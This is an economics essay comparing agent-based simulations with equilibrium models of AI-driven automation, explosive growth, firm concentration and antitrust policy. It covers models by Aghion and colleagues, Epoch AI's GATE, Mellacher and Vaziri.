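capital income ÷ labour income = (automated tasks ÷ human tasks)² ÷ capital per worker

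Capital is measured so that one unit does as much of a task as one worker. If machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital per worker, capital gets a third of income. If machines' share of tasks then rises to three-quarters, capital's share of income stays at a third if capital per worker rises ninefold.

In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Growth settles at 2%, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income when machines do nearly all tasks. This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. It also fails if automation is too fast relative to investment, and capital's share of income can then approach 100%.

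Dawid and Neugart's simulated firms multiply the outputs of their tasks together, as in Zeira's model, so their results leave out this protection for wages. A modeller could add it by changing one equation.

Equations can also settle questions about limits. Aghion and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite in finite time if:

(σ ÷ (1 − α)) × (β ÷ (1 − φ)) > 1

Here α and β are the shares of production and research tasks that machines do, σ is how strongly ideas raise output, and φ is how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If α, β and φ are all one half, any σ above one half produces the explosion, so it does not require full automation. A simulation cannot prove this, because it runs for a limited number of periods and a computer can only store finite numbers.

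They don't predict such an explosion. Computers had become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth, as one would expect from the weak-link argument. In another version, each innovation has one step that AI can do and one that needs people. The faster AI works, the sooner a rival's innovation replaces the previous one, so the reward for the human step falls and growth can slow.

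They discuss competition between firms mostly in words. AI might help firms reverse-engineer leading products. Some imitation could push leaders to innovate to stay ahead, but too much would take away the reward for innovating. Control of data could also keep new platforms out. Their formal models of automation have no individual firms, so they can't calculate which of these effects would be larger.

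### A single planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models how AI is developed and run. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Training with more compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and running AI on more compute provides more "digital workers" for those tasks. The digital workers combine with people, capital and a fixed resource such as land to produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

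In GATE, a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. The planner may invest heavily now because chips will be able to do more tasks later. In Mellacher's model, by contrast, a firm's research staff depends on its current production, and the firm cannot invest for a distant payoff. GATE can therefore calculate how much investment in compute the prospect of automation justifies, but Mellacher's model can't.

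Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures" and left competition for later work. The model therefore has no market shares to measure and no firms that can enter or fail. Workers whose tasks are automated either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force, depending on the setting. The model has no new tasks and no productivity growth unrelated to AI. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, or make it undervalue the wider benefits of research.

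Other models can use the part of GATE that turns spending into compute. An economist could use it to set how quickly AI raises invention and imitation capabilities in an agent-based model, instead of picking a single multiplier.

Equilibrium models can include competition. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, model oligopolies, entry costs and a changing number of potential competitors. They needed changes in both technology and market structure to match data on markups, job reallocation and costs. Simulation and equilibrium models therefore differ less in whether firms are unequal than in how firms make decisions and whether their plans have to be consistent.

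### The case for simulation

Axtell and Farmer present agent-based modelling as a way to relax the conventional assumptions of economic models. Dosi and Roventini (2019), who support the K+S family, go further in *More is Different ... and Complex! The Case for Agent-Based Macroeconomics*. They argue that macroeconomics took a wrong turn in the 1970s, when it began to rely on a fictitious rational agent who represents everyone. In their view, this assumption avoids explaining how the separate decisions of many agents add up, which is what macroeconomics should do.

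One example is the K+S slump in which many firms buy labour-saving machines at once and all lose customers, though none of them intended it. This can't happen in GATE, because a planner controls every investment and would foresee and avoid the slump.

The assumption that firms have limited foresight is easier to defend for AI than for many other subjects. Firms in Akcigit and Ates's model know the odds of every future change in their industry, but real firms have no record from which to learn how often AI will let a laggard overtake a leader. Simulated firms that extrapolate from the recent past will make mistakes, and real firms will too, though not necessarily the same ones.

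Outcomes can also depend on history. In Dawid and Hepp's simulations, concentration was still rising long after a 20-year burst of technical progress had ended. In the stripped-down diffusion model, temporary changes have no lasting effect. If diffusion slowed for 20 years and then recovered, the share of industries with a leader would return to within one percentage point of its old level in about seven years. Whether a temporary AI advantage can entrench a firm permanently is one of the main questions about concentration, and a model that always returns to the same steady state rules out this possibility by construction. More elaborate equilibrium models can have several steady states, but economists often assume there is only one.

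Farmer (2025) argues that agent-based models deserve more attention from mainstream economists. Some of them now forecast about as well as standard models, but the ones that do leave out invention and copying.

### Rules that may change with policy

The best-known objection comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a pattern of behaviour observed under one policy may change under another, because people adjust. Mellacher's profit ceiling, which represents a dominant firm's wish to deter entrants, is an example. It stays at 33.2% even in the runs where he makes copying much easier, although a firm facing many more potential entrants would probably choose a different ceiling.

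One reply to the critique is that some rules do adapt. In Mellacher's model, firms re-estimate their rivals' output every quarter, so their production responds when the government splits a competitor. Modellers of the K+S family add that real managers use rules of thumb, such as a fixed markup over cost, and don't recalculate everything after each change in the law. Fierro, in a thesis on agent-based macroeconomics, calls stock-flow consistency a necessary antidote to the critique. In a stock-flow consistent model, every payment is someone else's income and every debt is someone else's asset, whatever the policy. This rules out impossible outcomes, but it doesn't determine whether a firm would cut its research.

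The same objection applies to equilibrium models wherever they treat behaviour as a constant, such as a fixed diffusion rate. Aghion and colleagues suggest that if AI made copying very fast, inventors might stop patenting and keep their techniques secret. Diffusion would then depend on what firms decided to disclose, and a model with a fixed rate would miss this.

### Learning firms and the Cournot outcome

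Critics also say that modellers can choose any behavioural rules they like. A situation usually has one best response but many worse ones, and a modeller could pick whichever of these produces the desired result.

One defence is to check that the rules lead to a known answer in a simple case. When technology and population were fixed, Mellacher's forecasting firms converged on the textbook Cournot equilibrium, in which each of N equally productive firms makes:

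output = productivity × spending × (N − 1) ÷ N²

If spending is 100 and productivity is 1, ten firms make 9 units each.

A similar-looking rule would fail this test. Suppose each of the ten firms expected its rivals to repeat last quarter's output, and all of them started 1% above the equilibrium. Each would cut its output to 8.64 units, 4% below the equilibrium. The next quarter they would all raise it to 10.4, 16% above, and the swings would keep growing. Mellacher's firms fit a trend to the industry's whole history, so one unusual quarter matters less as the record gets longer, and the swings die out. These swings may also be why industries with many firms took longer to settle.

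The check covers only part of the objection because it tests output with technology fixed. The concentration results come from an economy where technology keeps changing and the equilibrium moves before firms reach it. The fitted profit ceiling would also stop an industry of two or three firms from settling at the Cournot outcome, because it makes them produce more. The check also doesn't test the 2% research rule, which has no comparable benchmark.

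### Parameters, causes and code

The large K+S model has 93 parameters and starting values, and the data often can't determine even a few. Supporters reply that modellers can observe some of them directly and test the others over wide ranges. Using smaller models also reduces the problem, but conclusions from a model with few parameters can still be fragile. In the simplest case studied by Aghion and colleagues, full automation of research makes growth explode if φ is above zero and slow down if it is below. Their results also depend heavily on whether tasks are hard to substitute for one another. However, it is much easier to see which assumptions matter in a small model than in one with 93 parameters and starting values.

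The same goes for tracing a result to its cause. An economist can differentiate the formula for the share of industries with a leader and see the effect of diffusion alone. With a simulation, economists usually switch off one mechanism and run the model again, as Mellacher did with only entrepreneurs or only established firms' research. This works well for a small model, but in a large one the effect of switching off a mechanism depends on which others are still running, so the number of experiments grows quickly.

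Readers can check a short proof by hand, but rebuilding a simulation from its published description often requires guessing. Mellacher's text and equation differ on when the profit ceiling applies, and in several K+S papers the text conflicts with the parameter tables. Public code is the best remedy, though the program may still not do what the paper describes. A supporter quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Agent Based Modelling Comes of Age* says that better software libraries, calibration methods and data have removed many of the technical barriers. Large equilibrium models also depend on code. Epoch AI, for example, solves GATE numerically.

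### Who pays for antitrust

Both kinds of model can be used to study the effects of stronger antitrust enforcement. *Antitrust Law and Business Dynamism* (Vaziri, 2022) estimates an equilibrium model with innovation and oligopolies, in which firms can act strategically to eliminate competitors. The table compares its results with those from Mellacher's runs in which the antitrust rule stays in force after 1980.

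| Effect of stronger antitrust | Vaziri | Mellacher |
|---|---|---|
| Firm entry | Rises | Unclear |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Rises |
| Labour share | Rises | Rises |
| Research | Innovation rate falls | Fixed at 2% of production staff |
| Workers | Better off | Real wages 30% higher |
| Owners | Unaffected | Real profits 25% lower |

Vaziri finds a welfare gain equivalent to a rise in consumption of up to 16%, nearly all of which goes to workers. The policy should face little opposition if owners lose nothing, but they would have a strong reason to lobby against it if they lost a quarter of their profits.

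Some of the disagreement may come from what the two economists measure. Mellacher compares profits in the last simulated quarter, while a welfare measure usually adds up consumption over many years. Faster growth could eventually make up for owners' lost profits. In his runs with lasting antitrust, productivity grows about 0.05 percentage points faster per quarter, and at that pace profits would need about another 145 years to catch up with the baseline.

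Research spending could also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Vaziri's firms innovate less under stronger enforcement, which may save their owners money, whereas Mellacher's firms can't cut their research. In Mellacher's model, the owners' share of income falls by 6.8 percentage points, and research wages are only about 1.7% of income, so even firms that stopped all research would recover no more than a quarter of the loss.

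Mellacher's government also splits firms that have grown large, and his firms can't merge, whereas some equilibrium models concentrate on mergers. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2021), in *The Dynamic Effects of Antitrust Policy on Growth and Welfare*, estimate that existing antitrust policies already raise growth and welfare. Guthmann and Rahman (2025) find that competition policy helps mainly by encouraging innovation, and much less by lowering markups. In Mellacher's runs, faster productivity growth accounts for a little under half of the 20% gain in output by the end, and most of the rest probably comes from firms holding back less production.

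In Guthmann and Rahman's model, mergers also encourage people to start firms by raising profits, so blocking mergers reduces entry. Mellacher's model leaves out this effect because its entrepreneurs can never sell a company. The effect matters for AI, where many start-ups aim to be bought by a larger company. He could add it by letting leaders buy young firms and letting entrepreneurs include the likely sale price in their expected profit.
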